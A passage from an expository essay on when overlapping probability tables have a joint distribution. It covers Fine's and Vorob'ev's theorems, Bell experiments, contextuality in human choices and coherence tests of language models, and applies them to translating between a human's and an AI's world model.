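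*Universal Closest Refinement on Measurable Bipartite Relations* (2026) extends the max-flow min-cut formula to continuous scales. In the example, the flow can come arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it. This gap hardly matters for translating between world models, since nobody could distinguish a rule with no exceptions from one with an exception every million years.

### Translation tables that close a loop

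Most translations have exceptions that are too common to ignore, and somebody has to count them. Go back to the four binary variables H1 (healthy lake), H2 (stable fish stock), A1 and A2, leave the sensors aside, and let each variable be 1 half the time. The human's model and the AI's model each say how often their own two variables disagree, and two translation tables connect H1 with A1 and H2 with A2:

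| Pair | Origin of the figure | How often they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| H1 and H2 | Human's model | 5% |
| H1 and A1 | Translation table | 10% |
| H2 and A2 | Translation table | 10% |
| A1 and A2 | AI's model | 30% |

The tables are locally consistent, and any three of them have a joint distribution. Without the table for H2 and A2, for example, the other three link the variables in a chain from H2 through H1 and A1 to A2. You can draw H2 first, then each later variable from its probabilities given the one before it.

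All four together are incompatible. Whenever A1 differs from A2, at least one of three things must have happened: A1 differs from H1, H1 differs from H2, or H2 differs from A2. If none of them had, all four variables would be equal. So in any joint model

P(A1 ≠ A2) ≤ P(A1 ≠ H1) + P(H1 ≠ H2) + P(H2 ≠ A2) = 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.25,

and the AI's model says 0.30.

Koperberg's version of Strassen's theorem gives the same answer. If H1 = A1 and H2 = A2 always held, A1 and A2 could differ only on days when H1 and H2 differ. But A1 and A2 differ on 30% of days, and H1 and H2 on only 5%, so on at least 25% of days, at least one of the two rules must fail. The translation tables allow this on at most 10% + 10% = 20% of days.

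So the two models differ too much for translations this accurate. If the error rates were 13% instead of 10%, there would be no conflict. Finding no conflict is therefore only weak evidence that a translation is accurate, because less accurate translations are easier to fit to the two models.

The theorem about common extensions of two models doesn't apply directly to four tables. Its proof relies on slicing a weighted sum into events that each belong to a single model, and a sum that mixes events from several tables can't be sliced this way. Cardona and colleagues ask whether there is a clear and general theorem for three or more models. Fremlin does give a condition for any number of models. It concerns lists of events, each taken from one of the models, with repeats allowed. If every possible state belongs to at least m of the events in a list, their probabilities must add up to at least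 m. A joint model exists, at least in the finitely additive sense, if and only if every list meets this condition.

Four events are enough to show the conflict in the loop. Every state belongs to at least one of the events A1 = A2, A1 ≠ H1, H1 ≠ H2 and H2 ≠ A2, so their probabilities must add up to at least 1. But they add up to only 0.70 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.95.

The difficulty is that the lists can be of any length. Fremlin shows that one event from each model is not always enough, using three numbers, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The rules require their sum to be at most 3/2 and the sum of their squares to be at most 1. No choice of one event per number reveals a conflict. But the sum has an average of 3/2, so it would always have to equal 3/2, and the squares would likewise always have to add up to 1. The points that satisfy both equations form a circle on which no coordinate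 drops below about 0.09, whereas a number spread evenly between 0 and 1 falls below that value about 9% of the time.

### Fine's theorem

For four binary variables in a loop, eight inequalities settle the matter. Number the four disagreement probabilities d1 to d4, in any order. The full set is:

| No disagreement exceeds the other three combined | No three exceed the fourth by more than 2 |
|---|---|
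| d1 ≤ d2 + d3 + d4 | d1 + d2 + d3 ≤ 2 + d4 |
| d2 ≤ d1 + d3 + d4 | d1 + d2 + d4 ≤ 2 + d3 |
| d3 ≤ d1 + d2 + d4 | d1 + d3 + d4 ≤ 2 + d2 |
| d4 ≤ d1 + d2 + d3 | d2 + d3 + d4 ≤ 2 + d1 |

All eight are necessary because going once round the loop brings you back to the value you started from, so the value must have changed an even number of times. The left column rules out exactly one disagreement, and the right column exactly three.

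Arthur Fine proved in 1982 that the eight inequalities are also sufficient for locally consistent tables. This is easy to see when every variable is 1 half the time. Adding a fifth disagreement probability, x, between H1 and A2 splits the loop into two triangles. In a triangle of binary variables, either all three agree or exactly one differs from the other two. If the disagreement probabilities are p, q and r, the variable between sides p and q differs from the other two with probability (p + q − r)/2, and all three agree with probability 1 − (p + q + r)/2. A joint distribution for the triangle exists if none of these values is negative, so r must lie between |p − q| and the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q.

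The triangle with H2 has sides of 0.05 and 0.10, so x must lie between 0.05 and 0.15. The triangle with A1 has sides of 0.10 and 0.30, so x must lie between 0.20 and 0.40. No value of x satisfies both. When the two ranges overlap, any x in the overlap gives each triangle a joint distribution, and we can join the triangles into one model by making H2 and A1 conditionally independent given H1 and A2. The ranges overlap exactly when the eight inequalities hold.

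Halliwell (2014), in *Two Proofs of Fine's Theorem*, gives a geometric argument for the same case. Apart from a change of sign, the argument represents each variable by an arrow from a common point, picks a direction at random, and sets a variable to 1 if its arrow is within 90° of that direction. Two variables then disagree with a probability equal to the angle between their arrows divided by 180°. In the lake example, the arrows for A1 and A2 must be 54° apart, but the angles from A1 to H1, H1 to H2 and H2 to A2 are 18°, 9° and 18°, which add up to only 45°, so no such arrows exist. Halliwell shows that whenever the eight inequalities hold, four arrows with the right angles exist, and the random direction gives the joint distribution.

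Physicists usually write these inequalities in terms of correlations and call them the CHSH inequalities, after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. The correlation of two variables is 1 − 2d, which here gives 0.9 for H1 and H2, 0.8 for each of the two translations, and 0.4 for A1 and A2. The inequality requires the sum of the first three correlations minus the fourth to be at most 2, but here it is 2.1.

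A useful translation between a human and an AI would involve far more than four variables. *New Bell-Type Inequalities for N > 4* (Suppes and Zanotti, 1991) shows that larger collections must satisfy many more inequalities. Satisfying the eight inequalities for every loop of four variables therefore does not guarantee that a large set of translation tables has a joint model.

### Which claim to give up

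The arithmetic doesn't show which figure in the lake example is wrong. The conflict is 5 percentage points, and changing any one of the four figures by that much removes it. The human's 5% could rise to 10%, either translation error could rise from 10% to 15%, or the AI's 30% could fall to 25%.

The conflict might also be noise. If each figure comes from its own random sample of 100 days, the standard error of the gap is about 6.6 points, so a 5-point conflict could easily be due to chance. With 700 days per figure, the standard error falls to 2.5 points, and the conflict is hard to attribute to chance. If sampling error is the only problem and the samples are equally large, the best correction changes the least certain figures most, giving roughly 5.5% for the human's model, 11% for each translation and 27.6% for the AI's model. But the human's 5% may be a belief that isn't based on any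 count, in which case there is no sample size to put into the formula.

Counting all four variables on the same days is a better test. The resulting frequencies can't conflict, because the list of days gives a joint distribution. A conflict can therefore arise only between figures that come from different days, different lakes or different ways of asking. For example, people may have checked H1 against A1 only on days when the water was clear enough to judge, while the AI's 30% covers the whole year. Both figures could then be right for the days they describe. The figure that changes most when all four variables are counted together is the natural one to suspect.

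Fritz and Chaves (2011), in *Entropic Inequalities and Marginal Problems*, describe a similar conflict between three coins that can only be flipped two at a time. They attribute it to either a systematic error or a mechanism that makes the results depend on which two coins are flipped together. Experiments on entangled particles have produced conflicts of this kind with four variables. Translated concepts can conflict in a more ordinary way, when the same word means different things in different comparisons. For example, "stable" may mean stable over several years when the human relates the fish stock to the health of the lake, but it may mean that today's catch was normal when somebody labels days to compare H2 with A2.

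If so, H2 is two variables, and the loop becomes a chain of five variables, which always has a joint distribution. The two meanings of "stable" must then differ on at least 5% of days to account for the gap between 25% and 30%. This repair keeps all four figures, but the human has to decide which meaning matters before using A2 to judge a plan.

Otherwise, the human has to give up one of the figures, and the consequences depend on which. A mistake in the human's own model is probably the easiest to accept. If the human learns that the fish stock doesn't match the health of the lake on 10% of days, the stock is a worse indicator than the human thought, but a healthy lake is still worth as much as before.

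A mistake in a translation table changes how the human values the AI's states. With the original table, A1 = 1 means a healthy lake with probability 0.90. With an error rate of 15%, that probability drops to 0.85. If the human discarded the table for H2 and A2, the other three figures would still imply that H2 and A2 disagree between 15% and 45% of the time, so A2 = 1 would mean a stable stock with probability between 0.55 and 0.85.

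Replacing the AI's 30% with 25% in the joint model is reasonable if the counts show that A1 and A2 disagree less often. But the AI will still plan as if they disagreed on 30% of days, so the joint model will be wrong about what the AI expects from its own plans.

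## Vorob'ev's theorem: which overlaps guarantee a joint distribution

The four tables around the lake conflicted because of their numbers, but any three of them have a joint distribution whatever their numbers are, as long as they are locally consistent. The difference comes from the overlap pattern, which lists the variables that appear together in each table. Vorob'ev (1962), in *Consistent Families of Measures and Their Extensions*, proved that every locally consistent family of tables with a given overlap pattern has a joint distribution if and only if the pattern is acyclic.

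If the pattern of overlaps is acyclic, tables that agree on their shared variables always have a joint distribution. If the pattern is cyclic, some tables that agree in this way have a joint distribution and others do not.

### Coalition games and databases

The theorem came out of the study of coalition games (Trandafir, Kelleher and Cabello, 2025, *Memory cost of quantum contextuality with Pauli observables*). In such a game, the members of a coalition coordinate their moves, and a player can belong to several coalitions. If each coalition chooses a joint distribution for its members' moves, it isn't obvious that the players can follow all of these distributions at once.

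Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis found the same patterns in 1983 while working on databases, apparently without knowing Vorob'ev's paper. A database relation lists the combinations of values that occur, without their frequencies. One relation might list which fish live in which lakes, and another which pollutants each lake contains. Beeri and colleagues showed that relations that fit together in pairs are guaranteed to be extracts from one large relation exactly when the pattern of their overlaps is acyclic.

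In *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*, Atserias and Kolaitis (2020) prove a theorem that covers both results. The theorem allows table entries from any number system in which non-zero values never add up or multiply to zero. With the entries "true" and "false" it gives the database theorem, and with non-negative real numbers it gives Vorob'ev's. The same patterns are therefore safe whether a table lists what can happen or how often it happens.

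### The reduction algorithm

Vorob'ev's own definition of a safe pattern is awkward to apply. Atserias and Kolaitis show that it is equivalent to a simple test, which Graham published in 1979. The test has two steps:

1. If a variable appears in only one table, delete it from that table.
2. If all the variables of one table appear in another, delete the first table.

Repeat these steps until neither applies. The pattern is acyclic if nothing is left, and the order of the deletions makes no difference.

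| Pattern | Tables | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | H2H1, H1A1, A1A2 | H2 goes, then the table left with only H1. H1 goes, then the table left with only A1. A1 and A2 go last. | Acyclic |
| Triangle of pairs | XY, YZ, XZ | Every variable is in two tables and no table contains another, so neither step applies. | Cyclic |
| Triangle with the triple table | XY, YZ, XZ, XYZ | The three pairs go, because XYZ contains them. X, Y and Z then appear in one table only. | Acyclic |
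| Loop of four | H1H2, H2A2, A2A1, A1H1 | Neither step applies. | Cyclic |

If the tables left after either step have a joint distribution, so do the tables before it. When a variable appears in only one table, we can put it back by drawing it from its distribution given the other variables in that table. When one table includes all the variables of another, local consistency makes the smaller table a marginal of the larger.

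Adding the triple table makes the triangle safe, even though it adds a requirement, because the triple table is itself a joint distribution for X, Y and Z, and local consistency requires it to match all three pair tables. If the pair tables are incompatible, any triple table will disagree with at least one of them.

Larger patterns can reduce to a triangle. In *Indistinguishability of causal relations from limited marginals*, Budroni, Miklin and Chaves (2016) run the algorithm on a pattern with six variables. The algorithm deletes three variables that each belong to only one table, then stops at three pairs that form a triangle. Adding a table for the three remaining variables lets it finish.

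### Joining the tables of an acyclic pattern

The algorithm also gives an order in which to build the joint distribution, which is the reverse of the order in which the algorithm removes the original tables. In this reversed order, the variables that each table after the first shares with the earlier tables all lie inside a single earlier table. This is the *running intersection property*.

Suppose we already have a joint distribution T for the earlier tables, and the next table is p. Let Z be the variables that p shares with T. They all lie inside some earlier table q. Since T reproduces q, it gives Z the same distribution as q does, and by local consistency p gives Z that distribution too. So T and p are two models that agree on everything they share, and the construction that joined the human's and the AI's models at the sensors applies:

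T_new = T · p / p(z),

with T_new = 0 wherever p(z) = 0. The new distribution reproduces both p and T, and therefore all the earlier tables. Repeating this until no tables remain proves that acyclic patterns are safe.

For the chain from H2 through H1 and A1 to A2, the result is

J(h2, h1, a1, a2) = p(h2, h1) · p(h1, a1) · p(a1, a2) / (p(h1) · p(a1)).

In the lake example, neighbouring variables in this chain differ on 5%, 10% and 30% of days, which correspond to correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. When every variable is 1 half the time, correlations multiply along such a chain, so J gives H2 and A2 a correlation of 0.288, which means they differ on 35.6% of days.

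In the fourth table, H2 and A2 go together 10% of the time. The proof doesn't cover this table, because no earlier table in the chain contains both H2 and A2. J therefore need not match the 10% figure.

Vorob'ev (1963), in *Markov Measures and Markov Extensions*, proved that an acyclic family of tables has exactly one joint distribution with the *Markov* property, which means that two groups of variables are independent given the variables that separate them. Joining the tables in a suitable order produces this distribution. Like the joint model built from the sensors, it is a default, since using it means assuming that variables have no connection beyond what the tables record.

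The order in which we join the tables matters even for some acyclic patterns. For example, if we have tables for XY, YZ and XYZ, we can start with XYZ, and the other two add nothing. But joining XY and YZ first makes X and Z independent given Y, which may not hold in the XYZ table. *Gamma Acyclicity, Annotated Relations, and Consistency Witness Functions* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2025) studies a stricter condition, γ-acyclicity, under which any order works if each new table shares a variable with the earlier ones. The paper extends this result from database relations to tables with many other kinds of entry.

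*Consistency of Relations over Monoids* (2023), by the same two researchers, considers entries that can be added but perhaps not multiplied. Cyclic patterns remain unsafe for all such entries, but acyclic patterns are safe only if the entries have what they call the transportation property. This means that we can always fill in a grid to match given row and column totals, provided the row totals and the column totals have the same sum. Whole numbers have this property, so tables that count days are as safe as tables of probabilities.

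Matching totals do not guarantee a joint table when every amount must be a sum of 3s and 5s. Suppose three boats each land 5 kilos of fish and five shops each buy 3 kilos, with all the fish packed in crates of 3 or 5 kilos. Both totals are 15 kilos, but no table can show how much each shop buys from each boat, because each boat's catch is a single 5-kilo crate, which can't be split and is too large for any shop.

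The latest extension concerns a common database repair, which deletes rows of one relation that match no row of another. A pattern is acyclic if and only if some fixed sequence of these deletions turns any set of relations with that pattern into a set that has a joint relation. Kolaitis (2026), in *Semijoins of Annotated Relations*, defines a similar operation for tables with counts and other kinds of entry, and proves that the equivalence still holds when the transportation property does. The repair fails on the cyclic triangle in which each pair of variables must differ, because every row of each table has a matching row in both of the others, so the program deletes nothing and the conflict remains.

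### Counterexamples for cyclic patterns

To prove the other half of the theorem, we need incompatible tables for every cyclic pattern. Loops are the easiest case. Suppose any number of binary variables form a ring, and each is 1 half the time. One pair of neighbours always differs, and all the other pairs always agree. The tables are locally consistent because they all give each variable the same probability of being 1. But they have no joint distribution, because the pairs that agree force all the variables to be equal, including the two that are supposed to differ.

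With three variables, this is the same triangle with the labels of one variable swapped. The logician Ernst Specker told it as a story in 1960. A seer will let his daughter marry only a man who can predict which of three closed boxes contain a gem. Each suitor has to predict either that at least two boxes are full or that at least two are empty. The seer tells him to open two boxes for which he made the same prediction, and one always turns out to be full and the other empty. The seer never lets anyone open all three, so nobody sees the contradiction.

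Some cyclic patterns contain no such ring. Take four variables W, X, Y and Z with tables for WXY, WXZ, WYZ and XYZ. Every two variables share a table, so any route around all four has a shortcut. Atserias and Kolaitis construct incompatible tables for this pattern by adapting an idea that Tseitin used in logic in 1968. Each variable takes the value 0, 1 or 2. The first three tables give probability 1/9 to each of the nine combinations whose sum is divisible by 3, and the last gives 1/9 to each of the nine whose sum leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3.

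Any two of these tables share two variables. For any values of those two, exactly one value of each table's third variable completes a row, so both tables give every pair of values probability 1/9. The tables are therefore locally consistent.

Suppose a joint distribution existed, and let w, x, y, z be any combination with positive probability. Each variable appears in three of the four tables, so the sums from the tables add up to 3(w + x + y + z), which is divisible by 3. But the four sums leave remainders of 0, 0, 0 and 1 when divided by 3, so their total must leave a remainder of 1. This is a contradiction, so no joint distribution exists.

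The same argument applies to the ring, with remainders after division by 2. Two binary values have an even sum if they agree and an odd sum if they differ, and each variable appears in two tables.

These two constructions are enough to give incompatible tables for every cyclic pattern. Every such pattern contains a set of variables on which, once we ignore the other variables and any tables contained in others, what remains is either a loop of at least four pairs or a family like the last example, with one table for each way of leaving out one variable. The triangle is the smallest case of this family. We use the incompatible tables on that set and give the ignored variables a constant value.

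The same result can be stated using a graph with a dot for each variable and a line between any two variables that share a table. The pattern is acyclic exactly when the graph meets two conditions. First, the graph must be *chordal*, meaning that every loop of four or more dots has a line joining two dots that aren't neighbors in the loop. Second, for every group of dots with lines between all of them, one table must contain all the variables in the group. The loop of four fails the first condition and the triangle of pairs fails the second.

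When tables have a cyclic pattern, failing to build a joint distribution by simple joining doesn't show that none exists. Atserias and Kolaitis illustrate this with 12 records of three variables, from which they make three pair tables. The records themselves are a joint distribution for these tables. But when they join two of the tables and then add the third, the result doesn't match all three, whichever two they start with.

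### Translation tables for the lake

Leaving the sensors aside, the human's table for H1 and H2 and the AI's table for A1 and A2 share no variables, so their pattern is acyclic. A translation table for H1 and A1 connects them in a chain, which is still acyclic. Any second pairwise translation makes the pattern cyclic. For example, a table for H2 and A2 closes the loop of four, and a table for H1 and A2 completes a triangle of H1, A1 and A2.

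If both models include the sensor reading O, a single translation table makes the pattern cyclic. The algorithm deletes H2 and A2, then stops with the pairs H1O, A1O and H1A1 left. In the earlier example with a single sensor, the two models restricted the probability that the lake is healthy and A1 = 1 to between 0.20 and 0.40. A translation table that sets this probability to 0.10 can match the models' overall probabilities for H1 and A1 and still have no joint distribution with them. A table that sets it to 0.30 has one, although the overlap pattern is the same.

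One remedy is to record the reading in the translation table as well. The table then covers H1, A1 and O, and the pattern is acyclic again. The figure of 0.10 could then arise only if the new table differed from one of the models in how H1 or A1 depends on the reading, and a direct comparison would reveal that difference.

Wider tables also solve the problem of the second translation. Suppose, again without the sensors, that people label H1, H2 and A1 together on some days, and H2, A1 and A2 together on others. These two tables cover all four pairs in the loop. If both give the same joint distribution for H2 and A1, the labels they share, then a joint distribution for all four labels exists. Adding links until every loop of four or more labels has a link between two non-neighboring labels is called *triangulation*.

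The same scheme works for larger models, but the tables grow quickly. With 20 binary variables on each side, the first table would contain all the human's variables and A1. The next would drop H1 and add A2, and so on. This takes 20 tables of 21 variables, each with about 2 million entries. By comparison, 20 pairwise translation tables have four entries each. Anyone translating between large models will probably have to accept a cyclic pattern and check whether their particular tables have a joint distribution.

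### Correlations

Correlations have a similar theorem. Suppose three numerical variables each have a variance of 1 and every two have a correlation of −0.6. Any two such variables are possible, but the variance of the sum of all three would be

3 + 6 · (−0.6) = −0.6,

and a variance cannot be negative. The lowest correlation that three variables can all have with each other is −0.5.

Often we know only some of the correlations. We can show which ones in a graph, with a line between two variables if we know their correlation. Grone, Johnson, Sá and Wolkowicz proved in 1984 that chordal graphs are again the ones for which we can always fill in the missing correlations, provided each group of variables with lines between all its members passes the variance test. A group passes if no weighted sum of its variables has a negative variance. The three correlations of −0.6 fail this test, so they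 don't contradict the theorem.

When four variables form a loop, the distributions of neighbouring pairs can agree on every shared variable and still have no joint distribution. We can represent each variable by an arrow, with the correlation between two variables equal to the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.9 means an angle of about 26°. If three neighbouring pairs have that correlation, the first and last arrows are at most 78° apart. A correlation of 0 between the first and last variables would require 90°, so no joint distribution has all four correlations.

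However, checking only the correlations can miss a conflict between the tables. The four correlations around the lake are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. The first three allow an angle of up to about 100° between A1 and A2, and a correlation of 0.4 needs only 66°, so four numerical variables with these correlations exist. But H1, H2, A1 and A2 take only two values each, and for such variables the four-table inequality rules out these correlations.

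### Bell experiments

Physicists have measured a loop of four tables that has no joint distribution. In a Bell experiment, two laboratories each receive one particle from a pair and choose between two measurements, each with two possible results. The first laboratory's measurements give the variables a1 and a2, and the second's give b1 and b2. Each trial yields one result from each laboratory, so repeated trials produce tables for a1b1, a1b2, a2b1 and a2b2.

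Barbosa (2014) explains in *On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages* how this fits Vorob'ev's theorem. The tables are locally consistent if the choice of measurement in one laboratory does not change the statistics in the other, which physicists call no-signalling. A joint distribution exists exactly when a *local hidden-variable model* can explain the results. In such a model, the particles could carry instructions for all four measurements before anyone chooses which to make.

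In 2015 Bas Hensen, Ronald Hanson and colleagues at Delft University of Technology ran one of the first tests that closed the two main loopholes together. Earlier tests had left open either that the laboratories could influence each other or that the detectors missed so many particles that the rest were unrepresentative. The Delft group used one electron in a diamond in each of two laboratories 1.3 kilometres apart. Each electron emitted a photon, and detecting both photons at a station in between indicated that the electrons were entangled. Each laboratory then chose a measurement at random and recorded the result before light from the other could arrive. The group counted every trial that followed a detection of both photons, so missed detections could not bias the sample.

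The group ran 245 trials. They measured a value of 2.42 ± 0.20 in the correlation form of the four-table inequality, where the limit is 2, so one pair disagreed more often than the other three combined, by about 21 percentage points. The corresponding gap for the lake was 5 points. If a local hidden-variable model were correct, the chance of a violation at least this large would have been at most 3.9%. That is fairly modest evidence alone, but two experiments with photons later that year made chance a far less plausible explanation.

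Quantum theory allows a value of up to about 2.83. At that limit, three correlations are 0.71 (an angle of 45°) and the fourth is −0.71 (135°). These correlations only just pass the test for numerical variables. The artificial loop, with three pairs that always agree and one that always differs, would reach 4, above the quantum limit.

The experiment uses a loop of four rather than Specker's triangle because ideal quantum measurements in a triangle always have a joint distribution. Ideal measurements give the same result when repeated and do not disturb measurements that can be made jointly with them. If every two of them can be made together, then all of them can. For every graph that is not chordal, however, *Necessary and sufficient condition for contextuality from incompatibility* (Xu and Cabello, 2018) shows how to construct ideal quantum measurements whose tables have no joint distribution.

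Vorob'ev's theorem also limits how widely such conflicts can spread. Barbosa adds a third laboratory, C, with the same two measurements as B, and averages the tables that A shares with each. Since C can make its second measurement while B makes its first, the averages include the triple tables a1m1m2 and a2m1m2, where m1 and m2 are the averaged measurements. These triples form an acyclic pattern, so the averages always have a joint distribution. For example, if A and B show the artificial loop and C's results are fair coin flips unrelated to the others, the average disagreements are 25%, 25%, 25% and 75%, exactly the limit set by the four-table inequality.

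The Delft result shows that four tables can be accurate and agree on everything they share, yet still have no joint distribution. The laboratories chose their measurements at random, so each table describes a random sample of the same sort of trial, and sampling from different populations can't explain the result.

It does not show that a human's concepts and an AI's features behave like entangled particles. Nobody can make both of a laboratory's measurements jointly on the same electron. *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (Budroni, Cabello and colleagues, 2023) points out that this alone does not rule out a joint distribution, because all the values might exist while measuring one of them disturbs the others. In the Delft test, the laboratories were too far apart for one measurement to disturb the other in time. At the lake, by contrast, people can usually record H1, H2, A1 and A2 on the same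 days, which rules out a conflict.

If labelling all four variables at once is too much work, they can copy the physicists' design and choose at random which pair to label each day. If each variable has a definite value every day, and people record it correctly whichever pair they are labelling, the four tables must be compatible, apart from sampling error. If a conflict persists over many days, the labels people give to one variable must depend on which other variable they label with it.

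## Beliefs elicited piece by piece from people and language models

In the earlier cases, the human and the AI each had one joint distribution over their own variables. In practice, somebody has to collect those beliefs, usually by asking about one or two variables at a time, and the answers aren't guaranteed to fit together. If no joint distribution is consistent with one party's answers, no common refinement can reproduce them. For example, suppose the human's answers are inconsistent in this way. If a joint model reproduced both parties' answers, summing over the AI's variables would give a joint distribution consistent with the human's answers, so no such model can exist. A more accurate AI or a better translation can't fix this.

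### Choices about the Snow Queen

*Snow Queen is Evil and Beautiful* (Cervantes and Dzhafarov, 2017) reports a January 2017 experiment based on Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tale. According to the on-screen instructions, Gerda and the Snow Queen are beautiful, while the Troll and the old Finn woman are unattractive. Gerda and the Finn woman are kind, and the other two are evil. Each of the 1,799 participants chose one of two characters and one of two characteristics, and the choices had to match the story. Each person saw only one of the four versions of the task.

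About 8% of people gave a combination that contradicts the story. The other 1,652 answered as follows:

| Characters offered | Characteristics offered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gerda, Troll | Beautiful, unattractive | Gerda and beautiful 88.7%, Troll and unattractive 11.3% |
| Gerda, Troll | Kind, evil | Gerda and kind 84.1%, Troll and evil 15.9% |
| Snow Queen, Finn woman | Beautiful, unattractive | Snow Queen and beautiful 83.7%, Finn woman and unattractive 16.3% |
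| Snow Queen, Finn woman | Kind, evil | Snow Queen and evil 62.6%, Finn woman and kind 37.4% |

These tables form a loop of four binary variables. If we code the answers "Gerda", "the Snow Queen", "beautiful" and "kind" as 1 and the alternatives as 0, the two answers always agree in the first three tables and always differ in the fourth. No joint distribution over the four variables has all four tables as marginals.

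But the tables are not even locally consistent. People chose "kind" 84.1% of the time when the characters were Gerda and the Troll, but only 37.4% when they were the Snow Queen and the Finn woman. Such shifts are normal, because people treat the other question as part of the one they are answering. Cervantes and Dzhafarov cite an earlier experiment in which people chose between a tiger and a cat. They chose the tiger 86% of the time when the other choice was between growls and whinnies, and 23% when it was between snorts and meows.

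The shifts alone therefore rule out a joint distribution. A more interesting question is whether the beliefs are inconsistent in any other way.

### Contextuality-by-default

Cervantes and Dzhafarov use a method called *contextuality-by-default*, which treats answers to the same question in two different tasks as two variables. "Kind or evil, asked with Gerda" is one variable, and "kind or evil, asked with the Snow Queen" is another. The four questions therefore give eight variables.

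If the two versions of a question get the answer 1 with probabilities p and q, they must differ with probability at least |p − q|. The method tests whether a joint distribution over all eight variables can reproduce the four tables while keeping the two versions of every question at this minimum. If so, the shifts in probability between versions are enough to account for the answers. Otherwise, the answers are called *contextual*.

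In the Snow Queen data, the probability of choosing Gerda shifts by 0.046 between tasks, beautiful by 0.050, the Snow Queen by 0.211 and kind by 0.467. The eight variables form a loop, and the value must change an even number of times around it. The fourth table always contributes one change and the other three contribute none, so at least one more change must come from a question whose two versions have different answers. The four probabilities of differing must therefore add up to at least 1. The shifts add up to only 0.774, so the data are contextual, with a shortfall of 0.226.

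Cervantes and Dzhafarov use correlations, which doubles the shortfall to 0.452. On the scale used here, their 99.99% confidence interval for the shortfall runs from 0.11 to 0.33. Including the answers that contradict the story reduces the shortfall to 0.14, with an interval that barely excludes zero.

The design did not force this result. Cervantes and Dzhafarov show that, even if everyone follows the story, moving the percentages in each table by 7 points can make the shifts large enough to explain everything. If the percentages were random, about two-thirds of cases would not be contextual.

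*True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making* (Basieva, Cervantes and colleagues, 2018) reports six more experiments, with 6,192 participants. In four of them, each participant made two of three choices for a fictional Alice, and the two had to be opposites. For example, Alice wants one high-calorie course and one low-calorie course, and the courses on offer are a starter and a main, a main and a dessert, or a dessert and a starter. The three choices form the triangle in which every pair must differ. The share of people who chose cake over coffee for dessert changed by 31 percentage points depending on which other course they were choosing, while the other two choices shifted by less than 1 point each. The three shifts total 0.32, again well short of 1.

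The remaining two experiments used loops of four. In five of the six experiments, the shifts added up to between 0.23 and 0.62, so the answers were contextual. In the sixth, which used coloured figures, the shifts added up to 1.49 and could fully explain the answers.

In every experiment, each person saw only one pair of questions. If everyone had answered all the pairs, their answers would have formed a joint distribution. People would also have remembered their earlier choices and either repeated or avoided them.

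### Influences that cancel out

Yearsley and Halliwell (2019), in *Contextuality in Human Decision Making in the Presence of Direct Influences*, object that an ordinary habit can produce the same data. Suppose people pick the first course by tossing a coin, then take the opposite for the second. Every option gets 50% in every task, so the percentages don't shift between tasks, and under contextuality-by-default the data are as contextual as possible. Yet multiplying the three tables together gives a joint distribution for all six answers, in which the starter chosen with a main course and the starter chosen with a dessert are separate coin tosses. The first choice determines the second every time, but this doesn't show up in the percentages for single questions.

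Contextuality-by-default excludes this explanation by requiring the two versions of a question to agree as often as possible. Physicists can justify a similar requirement by putting their laboratories far apart, but Yearsley and Halliwell doubt that psychologists have any equivalent. In 2017, Cervantes and Dzhafarov had explained that "direct influence" in their method means only a difference in percentages, and had argued that the known examples of influences that don't change the percentages are artificial. That argument is weak here, since choosing one course and taking the opposite for the other is a natural way to follow the instructions. Basieva and colleagues themselves describe an ordinary model that fits their four three-choice experiments exactly. In this model, each person has a definite preference for all three choices, gives the two relevant ones if the rules allow it, and otherwise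 picks an allowed pair at random.

The Snow Queen data are also about choices rather than beliefs. Everyone read the same four descriptions, which together form a consistent world model of four characters with two characteristics each. The answers had no joint distribution because people preferred different characters and adjectives in different tasks. So a set of answers can lack a joint distribution even if the world model behind it is consistent.

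Survey answers show less sign of contextuality, meaning incompatibility that shifts in the individual percentages can't explain. When pollsters ask two yes-or-no questions in both orders, the percentages often shift, but the share of people who give the same answer to both questions stays about the same. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) notes that this regularity held across 72 datasets. Basieva and colleagues point out that the regularity implies no contextuality.

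### Do language models obey the sum rules?

Language models are easier to test than people because each question can go to a fresh session that has no record of the others. In October 2026, *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven current models on the law of total probability. In one problem, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt includes each source's track record. Potash asks separate sessions for the probability that the plant will close, the probability that the Vigoum Gazette is a careful source, and the probabilities of closure if the Gazette is careful and if it is careless.

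The last three answers determine a joint table for closure and carefulness. The first has to match its marginal. For the correct answers, it does:

0.258 · 0.114 + 0.742 · 0.374 = 0.307.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, with median misses of 0.3 and 0.5 points. All seven models were nearly exact when a problem gave every number and needed only a short calculation. The models did worst when the evidence was in words and the claim combined several smaller claims. On those problems, Claude Haiku 5.5's average gap was about as large as the one between 40% and 60%.

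Within every model, answers with a large gap were also two to five times as far from the truth as answers with a small one.

Potash's test checks one equation at a time, while Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, check whether a whole set of answers fits one joint distribution. They treat a model's probabilities as betting prices and compute the largest guaranteed profit, per unit staked, from betting against the model. This profit is zero exactly when the answers fit a joint distribution. Otherwise, changing each probability by at most this amount is enough to make them fit one, and no smaller limit is enough.

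For example, a model gave probability 0.4000 to a stock's return falling between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 to between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to only 0.7833. Raising each of them by 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount makes the three consistent, so the guaranteed profit is 0.0111.

Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 answers from 15 models about 100 combinations of stock and date. With 14 questions about the next day's return, the average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, although the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

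Linking variables made answers less coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks, first separately and then together, the questions that covered both stocks raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the model's total score on the basic test. Adding questions can never lower the profit, so some increase is unsurprising. But in a separate comparison with the number of questions fixed, answers were still less coherent when the questions had richer logical links. This is a problem for building a large world model out of many small overlapping tables. Irrelevant details in the prompt could also increase incoherence tenfold.

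### Earlier tests and the search for contextuality

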